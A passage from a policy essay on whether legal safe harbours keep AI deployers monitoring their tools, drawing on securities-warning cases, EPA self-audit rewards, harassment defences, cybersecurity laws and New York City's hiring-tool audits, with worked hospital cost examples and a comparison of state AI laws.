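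The ruling gives companies a reason to revisit their warnings whenever something important happens. But it did not make Baxter liable. Easterbrook said Baxter might still qualify for the safe harbour if its internal documents showed that the warnings had covered the main risks.

Business lawyers disliked having to wait for that evidence. De Simone, Ingber and Creutz argued in *High Court Should Review Ruling on Securities Fraud "Safe Harbor"* that the decision appeared to conflict with those of other courts. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, complained in its *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher* (2005) that the ruling "eviscerates" the safe harbour. The foundation supports business defendants, but it had a point, because a company that has to hand over its files before it learns whether it is protected loses much of the safe harbour's benefit.

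Easterbrook thought the statute was partly to blame, because a company can't tell from the word "meaningful" what to write. He also saw risks in demanding too much detail. Baxter's rivals could have used a full account of the sterility failure to avoid the same mistake, and companies might stop publishing forecasts if the requirements were very detailed.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case. According to Perkins Coie's *Securities and Corporate Governance Litigation Group Update*, the ruling bound federal courts in only three states, but the firm advised all public companies to keep their warnings clear, current and tailored.

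### American Express and the unfinished review

American Express lost $182 million on risky bonds in the first quarter of 2001 and predicted that its losses for the rest of the year would be substantially lower. In early May, its chief executive learned that more losses were coming, though nobody yet knew how large. A team began to investigate, but on 15 May, before it had finished, the company repeated its forecast in an SEC filing. In July the team put the extra losses at $400 million, and American Express announced a total write-down of $826 million.

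In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York found the company's warning of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" too vague. The court paraphrased it as "if our portfolio deteriorates, then there will be losses in our portfolio". American Express had used the same language in filings made before it received the new information, which helped convince the court that the company had not tailored the warning to the forecast.

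American Express still won on the question of knowledge, though the court called it a close case. Executives knew that further losses were likely but had no estimate of their size, which suggested they had no sound basis for the forecast. But the company seemed to be trying in good faith to work out its losses, and the investors had suggested no motive for deception. The court found the innocent explanation more convincing.

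The unfinished review therefore helped American Express, because it was evidence of good faith and had not yet produced a figure that contradicted the forecast. If the team had reported its $400 million estimate on 14 May, the company could hardly have defended the filing it made the next day. A company could exploit this by investigating slowly.

That strategy has a limit. Paul Weiss note that investors can also prove knowledge by showing that executives knew they had no reasonable basis for a forecast. An executive who publishes a number knowing that nobody has checked it therefore takes a real risk, much greater than that of an executive who wrongly assumes somebody has.

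### Warning of something that has already happened

In April 2007 Harman, which made car audio and navigation equipment, said it expected to sell 618,000 portable navigation devices in the year to June, and that the plan was "proceeding". It had sold 300,000 in the first nine months, so it needed to sell more in three months than it had in the previous nine. Investors later alleged that Harman also held a large stock of obsolete devices that it could sell only at a heavy loss, if at all. When the company cut its profit forecast the following January, its shares lost nearly 40% in a day.

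A trial judge dismissed the suit because Harman had warned of risks. The federal appeals court in Washington revived it in *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2015), in an opinion by Judge Judith Rogers. The court held that the investors had plausibly alleged that the warnings were misleading because they left out historical facts about the devices that a reasonable investor would have wanted to know. Cohen Milstein, the law firm for the investors, says the rule means that a company cannot rely on a warning about a risk that has already come to pass. Lawyers for companies drew a similar lesson. *Court of Appeals Warns Against Complacency in the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* (Ericson and Kinser, 2015) discusses the decision as a reminder to keep warnings up to date.

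The courts have not settled whether a warning must reflect what was true or only what the company knew. A company has to find out what is going wrong if judges consider what was true, but if they consider only what it knew, a company that never counted its obsolete stock could go on warning that some stock might become obsolete. Harman asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may consider a company's knowledge when they assess its warnings, but the Court declined to hear the case in February 2016, as SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement System* records.

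The judges in *Slayton* had already struggled with this problem. Congress had told courts not to examine the speaker's state of mind under the warning route, but it also wanted companies to warn about what, at the time of the forecast, could "realistically" go wrong. The judges could not see how to decide what was realistic without a reference point, and suggested that Congress provide one.

Facebook faced a related lawsuit over its annual report for 2016, which warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and Facebook had known about it since 2015. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed investors to sue over the warning. The safe harbour for forecasts was not at issue, because the investors complained that the warning itself misrepresented the past.

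The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company must mention a past event that it does not expect to cause further harm. It heard argument in November 2024, then dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it. The ruling against Facebook therefore stands in the western states, but courts elsewhere can disagree. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati reasoned that a warning about what may happen does not imply that it has not already happened.

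### Do companies revise their warnings?

These decisions show what judges have required in a few disputes that reached appeal. Nelson and Pritchard studied what companies wrote. They estimated each company's yearly chance of facing a securities class action, then randomly chose 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies. Each high-risk company had been in the riskiest tenth at least once between 1996 and 2004, and the average estimated chance of a suit in that tenth was 13% a year. The low-risk companies' estimated chance never rose above about 1.5%.

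They then compared each company's warnings with those from the year before. To score the similarity, they broke both texts into overlapping three-word phrases and divided the number of phrases that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If each year's text has 1,000 different phrases and the two share 800, the score is 800 divided by 1,200, or 0.67. Identical texts score 1, and warnings by two different companies typically score about 0.02.

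From 1996 to 2004, most companies did not have to include risk warnings in their annual reports, so that period shows the effect of the safe harbour alone. In 2005 the SEC made the warnings compulsory for most public companies and required quarterly updates when risks changed materially.

| Median company | Before the SEC's rule (1996–2004) | After it (2005–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of suits: length of warnings | About 2,250 words | About 5,400 words |
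| Low risk of suits: length of warnings | About 240 words | About 2,600 words |
| High risk of suits: similarity to last year's text | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Low risk of suits: similarity to last year's text | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Before 2005, companies at higher risk of being sued wrote longer warnings and revised them more. After Nelson and Pritchard allowed for company size, growth and other differences, the high-risk companies' warnings were still nearly four times as long, and their similarity score was 0.13 lower. Their warnings were also more informative to investors. Longer warnings predicted bigger swings in the share price over the following year only when they came from high-risk companies.

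This supports the view that a conditional safe harbour can keep people attentive, but only if they fear being sued. The low-risk companies could have had the same protection by writing similar warnings, but most made little effort to do so. An employer that expects no suits over its hiring tool is in a similar position, so an optional safe harbour would probably do little to make it test the tool.

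Nelson and Pritchard conclude that the SEC's rule closed the gap between the two groups. This is partly right for length, since the low-risk companies' warnings grew about elevenfold but were still only half as long as those of the high-risk companies. The rule did not create a lasting habit of revision. Low-risk companies rewrote a great deal in 2005, when many had to produce a proper section for the first time, but their similarity score soon returned to its old level. Much of the gap in revision closed because high-risk companies began to repeat themselves more. This may be innocent, since most of a company's 5,000 words of warnings will still apply a year later.

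The comparison between the groups also has a weakness, because Nelson and Pritchard estimated the risk of a suit partly from falls in the share price and heavy trading. The high-risk companies so defined had more eventful years and more to report, and could have revised their warnings for that reason rather than from fear of being sued. When Nelson and Pritchard followed companies over time, those whose risk had risen added more words, but there was no sign that they revised a larger share of the text. Companies whose risk had fallen did not cut their warnings. Fear of suits therefore seems to lengthen warnings more reliably than it keeps them current.

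### What judges accept

Cazier and colleagues (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, studied how judges assessed the same warnings. They read over 500 opinions published between 1996 and 2015 on whether to dismiss suits over forecasts. Judges ruled on the warnings in 409 of those opinions, finding the warnings adequate in 264 and inadequate in 145.

Judges who approved warnings praised them as specific or detailed 57 times, but 47 times they gave no clear explanation. In 30 cases they mentioned length, and one judge noted approvingly that Motorola's warnings ran to more than eight pages. In 13 they relied on similarity to wording that an earlier court had approved, which does little to encourage companies to write their own. Judges who rejected warnings most often said that the company had left out an important risk (51 times). In 35 cases they found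 the warnings too vague, and in 20 they found that the supposed risk was already happening, much as in *Harman*.

Cazier and colleagues then analysed 144 suits filed from 2006 onwards, comparing each company's warnings with those of its most similar competitor. They measured specificity by counting names of people, organisations and places, along with dates and sums of money. The probability that a judge would find warnings inadequate was 7.6% lower for the longest quarter than for the shortest, and 13.7% lower for the least specific quarter than for the most specific. Vaguer warnings therefore did better in court, although Congress had said that boilerplate would not be enough.

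One likely reason is that vague wording covers more outcomes. A warning about "manufacturing capacity" covers a closure, a fire or a shortage of parts at any plant, while a warning that Baxter might close its plant in Ronneby, Sweden, would have covered only that closure. Listing specific risks also makes it easier for an investor's lawyer to spot the one the company left out.

The SEC's reviewers seem to push companies slightly in a similar direction. They often write to companies asking for more specific warnings. But companies whose wording was similar to others' in their industry were less likely to receive such a letter, with a difference of about 0.5% between the bottom and top quarters. In a sample of 200 letters about risk warnings, reviewers asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only seven times.

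Cazier and colleagues caution that their finding is a correlation and that vague warnings may have been better in ways they did not measure. The result for length also weakened once they controlled for the topics each company discussed. Companies that face suits are not typical, either. If investors' lawyers sue over specific warnings only when the case is strong, specific warnings will look worse in court than they are.

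### How both findings can be true

Nelson and Pritchard found that companies facing more suits revised their warnings more, while Cazier and colleagues found that judges treated vague warnings more favourably. The studies measure different things, and a company can rewrite its warnings every year while making them vaguer each time. It might replace a sentence about one unreliable supplier in Thailand with a paragraph on war, weather, strikes and disease anywhere in the world. The similarity score would fall, so the company would appear more attentive, and the broader wording might also protect it better in court.

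The periods also differ. The difference in revision was clearest before 2005, while Cazier and colleagues measured specificity in later filings. By then, companies had years of court decisions to learn from, and a rule required all of them to publish warnings.

Cazier and colleagues did not measure whether companies had updated their warnings, so their study does not show that judges tolerate outdated ones. *Asher*, *Slayton* and *Harman* are better evidence, and in all three the judges objected to warnings that events had made out of date. Together, the evidence suggests that courts punish an obvious failure to update but do not reliably reward a company for looking closely at its own problems. A company can satisfy the courts with broad wording and an occasional revision.

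### Did the act encourage forecasts?

The safe harbour does seem to have achieved Congress's main aim. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies were significantly more likely to issue forecasts after the act. Nelson and Pritchard also cite research finding that judges became more likely to dismiss claims about forecasts, and that American companies issued fewer forecasts than companies in Canada, where investors sue less often.

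Comparing the years before and after 1995 cannot separate the act's effect from that of the technology boom, when companies had plenty of good news to predict. Still, the finding fits the argument that fear of lawsuits keeps organisations quiet and that protection makes them more open. It gives less support to the claim that protection makes them look harder for trouble, because managers usually have forecasts already, for their own budgets, and the act made it safer to publish them. A hospital that has never tested its sepsis model, by contrast, has no results to publish.

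### From investors to patients

This safe harbour depends on what a company says, which is its largest difference from one for deployers. An investor who reads that Harman has too many obsolete devices can sell shares or offer less for them, but a patient who reads that a hospital's software sometimes misses sepsis can do very little. The hospital has to catch the missed cases, and a better warning does not do that. A company can also update its warnings using what its managers already know, while a deployer often has to run a test to find out about a problem.

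Investors are also unusually well placed to enforce the condition. They know they have lost money as soon as the share price drops, their combined losses can be large enough to attract specialist lawyers, and anyone can compare this year's published warnings with last year's. A tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's software has none of these advantages. Courts would therefore have fewer chances to notice that a deployer's safeguards were out of date, and their record on forecasts may be better than their record on deployers would be.

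Courts might find deployers easier to judge in one respect. Much of the trouble with the 1995 act comes from the word "meaningful", but a judge can easily see whether a hospital skipped an accuracy test that its policy required.

The closest parallel in AI law is the proposed RISE Act, which would also tie a developer's protection to what it publishes and what it has discovered. Evidence from securities law suggests that developers would respond by publishing long lists of general limitations and updating them after a public failure. A doctor would learn from such a list that the model may be less accurate for some patients, but not whether her patient is one of them.

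## Do rewards for self-auditing produce real checks or only paperwork?

A company can publish a list of warnings without testing anything. Some laws instead protect organisations that look for their own violations, as the Texas AI act does for deployers that discover one through testing. Supporters expect this protection to lead to more audits and earlier repairs, while critics expect firms to gain it through audits that change nothing.

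American environmental regulators and polluters have argued since the 1990s about whether rewards for self-auditing produce real checks. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) describes the two sides. Environmental groups called many of the legal protections for self-auditing firms a free pass for polluters and thought the government would have to inspect more. Supporters replied that firms would not audit themselves without protection, and that audits would let the government inspect less. The two sides so made opposite predictions about pollution, which researchers could test.

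### The EPA's offer to polluters

Since December 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for firms that find, report and fix their own violations. A civil penalty usually has one part based on how serious the violation was and another that recovers what the firm saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the first part entirely if the firm meets nine conditions. The firm must have found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system, report it within 21 days and usually correct it within 60 days. It gets no credit for a violation found through monitoring the law already required, or one that an inspector was about to find. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

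A firm that reports its own violation may still have to pay back what it saved by breaking the rule. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) gives the example of a facility that fails to sample its waste for several months. If the facility reports the lapse, it escapes the punitive part of the penalty but owes what the sampling would have cost, so it gains nothing by skipping the tests on purpose and reporting it later.

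This is closer to the reduced penalties that Arlen and Kraakman recommended than to immunity, and it leaves private suits alone. But most of the reduction doesn't depend on systematic checking. A firm that finds a violation by chance, then reports and fixes it, still gets 75% off the punitive part of the penalty. If that part is $100,000, an audit programme saves the firm only another $25,000, although a firm with a programme will also find more violations before an inspector does.

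### What firms report, and when

Many firms have taken up the offer. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, or about 1,100 a year. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports 538 disclosures and audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities.

Most disclosed violations are minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), whose study Stafford summarises, examined every case in the policy's public docket from 1994 to 1999 and found that over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. The agency's own figures fit this finding. In 25 years, it refused fewer than a dozen penalty reductions on the grounds of serious harm or imminent danger.

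One explanation is that the policy cuts a firm's bill by a larger share for minor violations. Suppose a firm saved $500 by not filing a form and faces a $20,000 punitive penalty. Confessing cuts its bill from $20,500 to $500. Another firm saved $500,000 by not installing a filter and faces a $50,000 punitive penalty. Confessing cuts its bill only from $550,000 to $500,000, and it must then buy the filter. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that firms might confess to small violations as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away from bigger ones.

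Still, minor disclosures do not prove that the audits were shallow. A firm can find a leaking tank and repair it without telling anyone, so a successful audit may never appear in the docket. Failing to report can still cause harm, because inspectors and neighbours rely on reports to learn what a factory releases.

The threat of inspection seems to affect which firms disclose violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, and if they would be immune from prosecution for what they disclosed. Stafford likewise found that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors visited them often. Other researchers have found no such effect. If the effect is real, the reward works mostly on firms that already expect to be inspected.

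### Did the firms that confessed improve?

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), the same two researchers, Toffel and Short, then asked whether disclosure led to better behaviour. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had identical records of air-pollution inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years.

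Toffel and Short counted abnormal toxic releases, such as those from spills and ruptured tanks, at facilities that had to report their releases. This is a sensible measure of whether facilities are really checking, because regular audits should catch worn equipment and lapsed training before they cause an accident, while filing a missing form would not prevent one.

| Facilities that disclosed | Change in abnormal releases | Change in inspections |
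|---|---|---|
| All | Down 20% | Down 17% |
| Clean recent record | Down 23% | Down 23% |
| Recent violations or enforcement actions | Down 7%, not statistically significant | No detectable change |

All the changes are relative to matched facilities that did not disclose. Overall, abnormal releases fell by about 0.35 from an average of 1.7 a year. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), concludes that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance, so they deserved the lighter scrutiny they received.

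This is the best evidence that a reward for self-auditing can produce real checks, but the facilities chose whether to disclose. A new plant manager who disclosed old violations might also have replaced old valves, even without the EPA's offer. Facilities also report their own releases, and may do so less carefully when they are inspected less often.

The evidence also conflicts on how inspectors respond. Stafford found that disclosing reduced inspections more for facilities with poor records than for those with good ones. Toffel and Short found the reverse. Stafford's study covered hazardous waste and a shorter period, so both results could be right. Her result is more worrying for AI regulation, because a landlord with a history of complaints could report a missing notice, receive fewer visits and never test whether its screening model rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group.

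### Secret audits and full immunity

Many states offered more than the EPA did. Some kept audit reports out of legal proceedings, though a firm usually loses this privilege if it does not correct the violation diligently. Some gave firms complete immunity from penalties for violations they reported themselves. In Guerrero and Innes's data, 26 states had one or both of these laws, and 19 had a policy modelled on the EPA's reduced penalties. Two states appear in both groups.

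Guerrero and Innes compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the fifty states between 1989 and 2003, using 22,408 observations. They controlled for lasting differences between industries in each state, national trends, and factors that changed over time, such as sales, population and voting.

| State law | Estimated effect on toxic emissions |
|---|---|
| Privilege for audit reports | Down 8.1% to 15.7% |
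| Complete immunity for reported violations | Up 4.5% to 11.7% |
| Reduced penalties for small businesses only | Down 8.7% to 11% |

The ranges come from different versions of the statistical model. Reducing penalties for all businesses had a weaker effect than reducing them only for small businesses. Audit privilege was also associated with fewer government inspections, while complete immunity was associated with more.

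The result for immunity fits Arlen and Kraakman's warning about firms with no residual liability. The result for privilege fits their view poorly, because they opposed privilege laws too. Privilege may have worked partly because a firm that has it still pays if inspectors find the violation themselves. Guerrero and Innes (2013) report the same pattern for privilege and sweeping immunity in the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes*.

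The separate estimates are less reliable than they look, because 20 of the 26 states had both laws and only six had just one. Adding the two effects together suggests that a state with both laws would have emissions about 4% lower than a state with neither. That modest benefit does not fit the idea that immunity always does damage. Guerrero and Innes also observed emissions, some of them legal, rather than audits, so they had to infer that firms looked harder.

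A similar study of AI deployers would have no equivalent of the emissions figures, which a separate federal law required factories to estimate and report. No hospital has to publish how many sepsis cases its software missed, so a state that made AI audits secret could not easily find out whether patients were better off.

### Harassment procedures as a legal defence

Employers have had a comparable reward since 1998, when the Supreme Court decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer is generally liable when a supervisor harasses an employee. But if the supervisor did not dismiss, demote or otherwise formally penalise the employee, the employer can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered.

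Employers usually try to meet the first condition with a written policy, training and a complaints procedure. The second condition gives employers an odd incentive, because the defence works best when the victim never complained. An employer whose staff distrust the complaints office can still win if the judge finds that distrust unreasonable.

In *Organizational Misconduct*, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec predicts that rules of this kind will fail. She argues that courts and agencies judge an organisation's care by whether it has compliance structures, but don't know enough to tell whether those structures work. Organisations therefore adopt largely cosmetic programmes that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct, and society bears both the misconduct and the cost of the useless programmes.

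Research on judges supports part of this. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) describes how grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later in court. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It found that employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of such procedures as evidence that no discrimination had occurred, without properly examining the procedures.

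Krieger and colleagues state that these studies use the same set of opinions, so the studies don't confirm each other independently. Nearly all of those opinions also predate the 1998 rulings, so they show that judges were already inclined to accept procedures at face value, but not how much the new defence added. And employers with good procedures may discriminate less, in which case they would win more often even before a sceptical judge.

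So it matters whether the procedures work. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs*, followed 805 companies over 32 years. They reasoned that women often leave jobs where they face harassment, so the number of women managers should rise after a programme that reduces it. The number fell after companies introduced grievance procedures or training that told employees which behaviour was forbidden. It rose after companies trained managers to look for signs of trouble and step in.

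The number of women managers is an indirect measure, since women leave jobs for many other reasons. Companies may also have introduced grievance procedures because harassment was already getting worse. But these explanations don't as easily account for the contrast between the two kinds of training. The managers' training taught people to watch for problems, while the grievance procedure relied on victims to come forward. An employer could set up a web form for complaints about its AI hiring model and cite it in court for years, even if no rejected applicant ever used it.

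### Cybersecurity programmes

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is a closer parallel to AI safe harbours because it rewards a continuing programme for managing a technical risk. A business that suffers a data breach can raise an affirmative defence to tort claims that it lacked reasonable security. To qualify, it must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme.

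Several states have passed their own versions. Connecticut's protects businesses only from punitive damages. Under Utah's, a business loses the defence if it knew of a specific threat, did not act on it in reasonable time, and the threat caused the breach. This rule could discourage businesses from looking for threats, but under the statute a risk assessment carried out to improve security does not count as notice of a threat. A business can therefore test its systems without risking its defence, but it could also commission an assessment, read about a serious weakness and ignore it.

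Florida's legislature passed a broader shield in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect people's data.

There is no good evidence yet on whether he was right. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these laws changed the number of breaches or the amount businesses spend on security. Such a study would be difficult. A retailer in Ohio may hold data on customers in forty states and be sued in all of them, so the Ohio defence removes only part of its risk. Better monitoring also uncovers more breaches, so a successful law could increase the number recorded.

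Even if Ohio's safe harbour clearly worked, the lesson would apply only partly to AI. Every state requires businesses to tell people when certain personal data has been stolen, so many victims learn of a breach and some of them sue. An Ohio business that neglects its security programme can therefore expect a judge to examine it after a serious breach. But a bank has no duty to tell each applicant when its lending model gets worse.

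### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI deployers. Since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

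The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women half as often as men complies as long as it posts the figure. But rejected applicants can then use the figure in a discrimination suit, and the city law does not protect the employer from it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rate of compliance is unknown, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. If an employer has no audit on its website, a candidate cannot tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law.

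The city's own checks did not settle the question either. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Operators on the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about these tools. The department had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

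The poor results of New York's law show what can happen when a regulator waits for complaints from people who do not know they have grounds to complain. They are not evidence that protection makes employers careless, because the law imposes a duty without offering a safe harbour. An employer that posted a bad result gave evidence to anyone suing it for discrimination, while one that posted nothing ran a small risk of a fine, starting at no more than $500, though fines can accumulate daily. A safe harbour might have encouraged more employers to publish, but with so little enforcement it would have had to protect them from discrimination suits as well as the city's fines.

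### A reward is worth only as much as the threat behind it

Enforcement matters even when the law relies on rewards. In Guerrero and Innes's model, as in Arlen and Kraakman's, a firm confesses only if that costs it less than the fine it can expect for keeping quiet. If the fine is $100,000 and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the violation, the expected fine is $10,000. Waiving the whole fine is therefore worth at most $10,000 to the firm, which will audit only if the audit costs no more than that. If the regulator cuts inspections until the chance is 1%, the waiver is worth at most $1,000, so even full immunity cannot make up for a lack of inspections.

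The EPA still poses an enforcement threat, so it has relief to offer firms that disclose violations. It concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases in its 2025 financial year, the most in nine years. But that count may overstate the threat. EDGI's *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, a critical commentary from a group that tracks environmental data, objects that the agency now relies almost entirely on administrative cases and seldom takes even the worst polluters to court. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reports that a policy introduced in early December 2025 told staff to prioritise achieving compliance when handling possible violations. If firms conclude that penalties are becoming less likely, they are likely to disclose less, whatever discount the agency offers.

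For AI deployers, too, inspection has to come from someone who does not rely on the developer's documents. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a developer that must meet a minimum standard of documentation before anyone will buy its system. The developer documents only enough to meet that standard. It spends more on reducing harm when evidence of harm is more likely to come out, and monitoring by the deployer makes that more likely. A deployer that cannot easily change suppliers gains little from such evidence, so it monitors less, and the developer then spends less on reducing harm.

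In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when changing suppliers is hard and 27% when it is easier. Strong independent audits, combined with easier switching, reduce it to zero. The deployer then stops monitoring too, because there is no harm left to find. That last result depends on the example's numbers and on an auditor who can see harm wherever it occurs, which few auditors of hospital or hiring software can do.

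The model has no safe harbour, but it does include how much of the harm the deployer bears. Halving that amount in the case with easier switching cuts the deployer's monitoring by nearly 40% and raises the chance of harm from 27% to about 32%. Protection for deployers could therefore make developers less careful as well. In the model, though, monitoring helps a deployer only by supporting a claim against the developer. A real hospital can also switch off a failing tool, which gives it another reason to monitor it.

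Inspections and penalties achieve little if they reward the wrong thing. Toffel and Short could distinguish real checking from paperwork only because they counted spills as well as disclosures. New York's audits produce a number, but the city does nothing when the number is bad, and employers rarely have to report any number under harassment law. A hospital could satisfy a similar rule by filing a report every quarter. To find out whether anyone was checking the hospital's sepsis model, an inspector would have to check a sample of the model's predictions and ask what the hospital did about the cases the model missed.

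## Which designs keep a deployer's reason to watch

If an inspector tests a sample of a sepsis model's predictions, the hospital has a reason to test them too. But a weakness elsewhere in the safe harbour can cancel out that incentive. For example, a hospital that would owe nothing regardless of what the inspector found could ignore the report.

### Six questions to ask of any rule

1. Does the deployer earn protection once, or keep it only by continuing to monitor? If it earns protection at installation, it has no legal reason to repeat its checks afterwards, and repeated checks are the ones people tend to skip. Securities cases suggest that courts can enforce a continuing condition, at least when the failure to update is obvious.

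2. Does protection end when the deployer learns of harm, or when it should have learned? If only actual knowledge counts, a deployer can stay protected by not looking. Adding "should have learned" closes that gap but makes the protection less certain, because a court decides afterwards what a careful deployer would have found. A legislature could limit the uncertainty by treating a deployer as knowing whatever the required tests would have shown, even if it never ran them.

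3. Does anyone outside the deployer check? Judges have often accepted employers' procedures at face value, and New York City's own checks missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found. The outsider needs to see results, since a deployer can produce a policy without testing anything.

4. What residual liability stays? A deployer that owes nothing has no financial reason to take precautions that the conditions leave out, or to stop using a tool that does more harm than good.

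5. Can claimants use monitoring records in court, and do victims still get the facts? Deployers may test less if every bad result helps a claimant, but a patient may have no other evidence. One compromise is to keep the deployer's own analysis out of court while making it hand over the logs and outputs. Federal law already does something similar for reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. Claimants generally cannot use the reports, but they can still get the medical records.

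6. If the law shields the developer, does someone else remain answerable? Pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the makers of old aircraft, but they were on board. A hospital has a comparable reason for care only if patients can still sue it.

How much each question matters depends on the deployer. Residual liability matters a great deal to a hospital whose patients are likely to sue. It matters much less to a landlord whose rejected applicants never learn about the screening software, so the landlord's reason to keep watching has to come mostly from the outside check.

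### What each design costs the hospital

In the invented hospital example, an AI tool has a 20% chance each year of silently deteriorating and causing $1,000,000 of harm. Monitoring costs $60,000 a year and prevents the harm 80% of the time. Unless the table gives another figure, 40% of harm leads to a paid claim.

| Rule | Expected yearly cost with monitoring | Expected yearly cost without monitoring | Does the hospital monitor? |
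|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, records do not affect claims | $76,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, records raise the chance of a paid claim to 90% | $96,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Negligence, courts always spot missing monitoring | $60,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Immunity earned at installation | $60,000 | $0 | No |
| Protection for a $10,000 paper programme | $60,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Protection for verified monitoring | $60,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
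| Records raise the chance to 90%, but damages fall to 40% for hospitals that monitor and report | $74,400 | $80,000 | Yes |

Ordinary strict liability gives the hospital only a weak reason to monitor. Monitoring saves it $64,000 in claims, so it would stop if monitoring cost more than that or, at the original price, caught fewer than 75% of failures.

When the hospital's records make it easier to sue, monitoring saves only $44,000 in claims. The hospital would go back to monitoring if it cost less than that, or if the records helped claimants less.

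A negligence rule gives the hospital a stronger reason to keep watching, but only if courts usually notice missing monitoring and rarely blame careful hospitals by mistake. Courts also have to tell adequate monitoring from a cheap imitation, because if they would accept a $10,000 programme as reasonable care, the hospital would buy that instead.

With immunity earned at installation, the hospital would monitor only if missed failures cost it enough in other ways, such as lost patients.

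A paper programme might consist of a written policy, a committee and an annual report, with nobody testing the tool. It costs the hospital $10,000 more than one-off immunity and protects patients no better. If a hospital lost its protection whenever a court recognised that its programme existed only on paper, it would start monitoring once courts did so more than 62.5% of the time. Inspections could also lead hospitals to monitor, but if inspectors visited one hospital in ten each year, the fine for a paper programme would have to exceed $500,000, which a small clinic could not pay.

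Under verified monitoring, a hospital owes no damages if someone outside it confirms that it is testing the tool and acting on the results. The figures are the same as for negligence, but the hospital learns before any harm occurs whether its monitoring is good enough. It would decline this protection if verification cost more than $20,000 a year. It would also decline if less than 30% of harm led to a paid claim, because the protection would then be worth less than the monitoring costs.

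With reduced damages, the hospital is only $5,600 better off if it monitors, so modest reporting costs could make it stop. Damages have to fall to about 55% of the ordinary amount or less for the hospital to keep monitoring. If hospitals that monitored still owed 60%, monitoring would cost $81,600 in total and the hospital would not do it.

If the hospital monitors under both designs, patients do better under reduced damages than under full protection for verified monitoring. Monitoring still misses about $40,000 of harm a year. Patients recover none of this under full protection, but they recover $14,400 if damages are set at 40%, which also leaves the hospital some reason to take other precautions. Cutting damages to 20% would give the hospital a larger incentive to monitor, worth $12,800, but patients would recover only $7,200.

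None of these protections can make a deployer monitor if it expects few claims. If only 10% of harm led to a paid claim, even full immunity would be worth only $20,000 a year to the hospital, far less than the cost of monitoring. Many employers and landlords probably expect few claims too, so the law would have to require them to monitor and penalize them if they didn't.

### How current laws and bills compare

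The preemption row below assumes a federal statute that blocks state-law damages suits, not just AI-specific state laws.

| Law or bill | Must monitoring continue? | Does knowledge of harm end protection? | Who outside checks? | What liability stays? | Can victims get the facts? | Who is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 (repealed) | Yes, with yearly checks | Partly: deployers had to report discrimination they found | Attorney general, on request | Private suits under other laws | Through a suit | Developer and deployer |
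| Colorado 2026 | No | It can, for knowing violations | Attorney general, with few staff | Private suits under other laws | Through a suit, plus details of the tool on request | Developer and deployer, by share of fault |
| Texas | No | No: discovery can create a defence | Attorney general, after a complaint | Suits under other laws | Through a suit under another law | Each for its own violations |
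| Maryland HB 712 | Only as the deployer's own policy requires | Partly: knowledge could help to rebut the presumption | Nobody before a suit | Negligence, and product claims if the claimant rebuts the presumption | Through a suit | Developer, or deployer in some cases |
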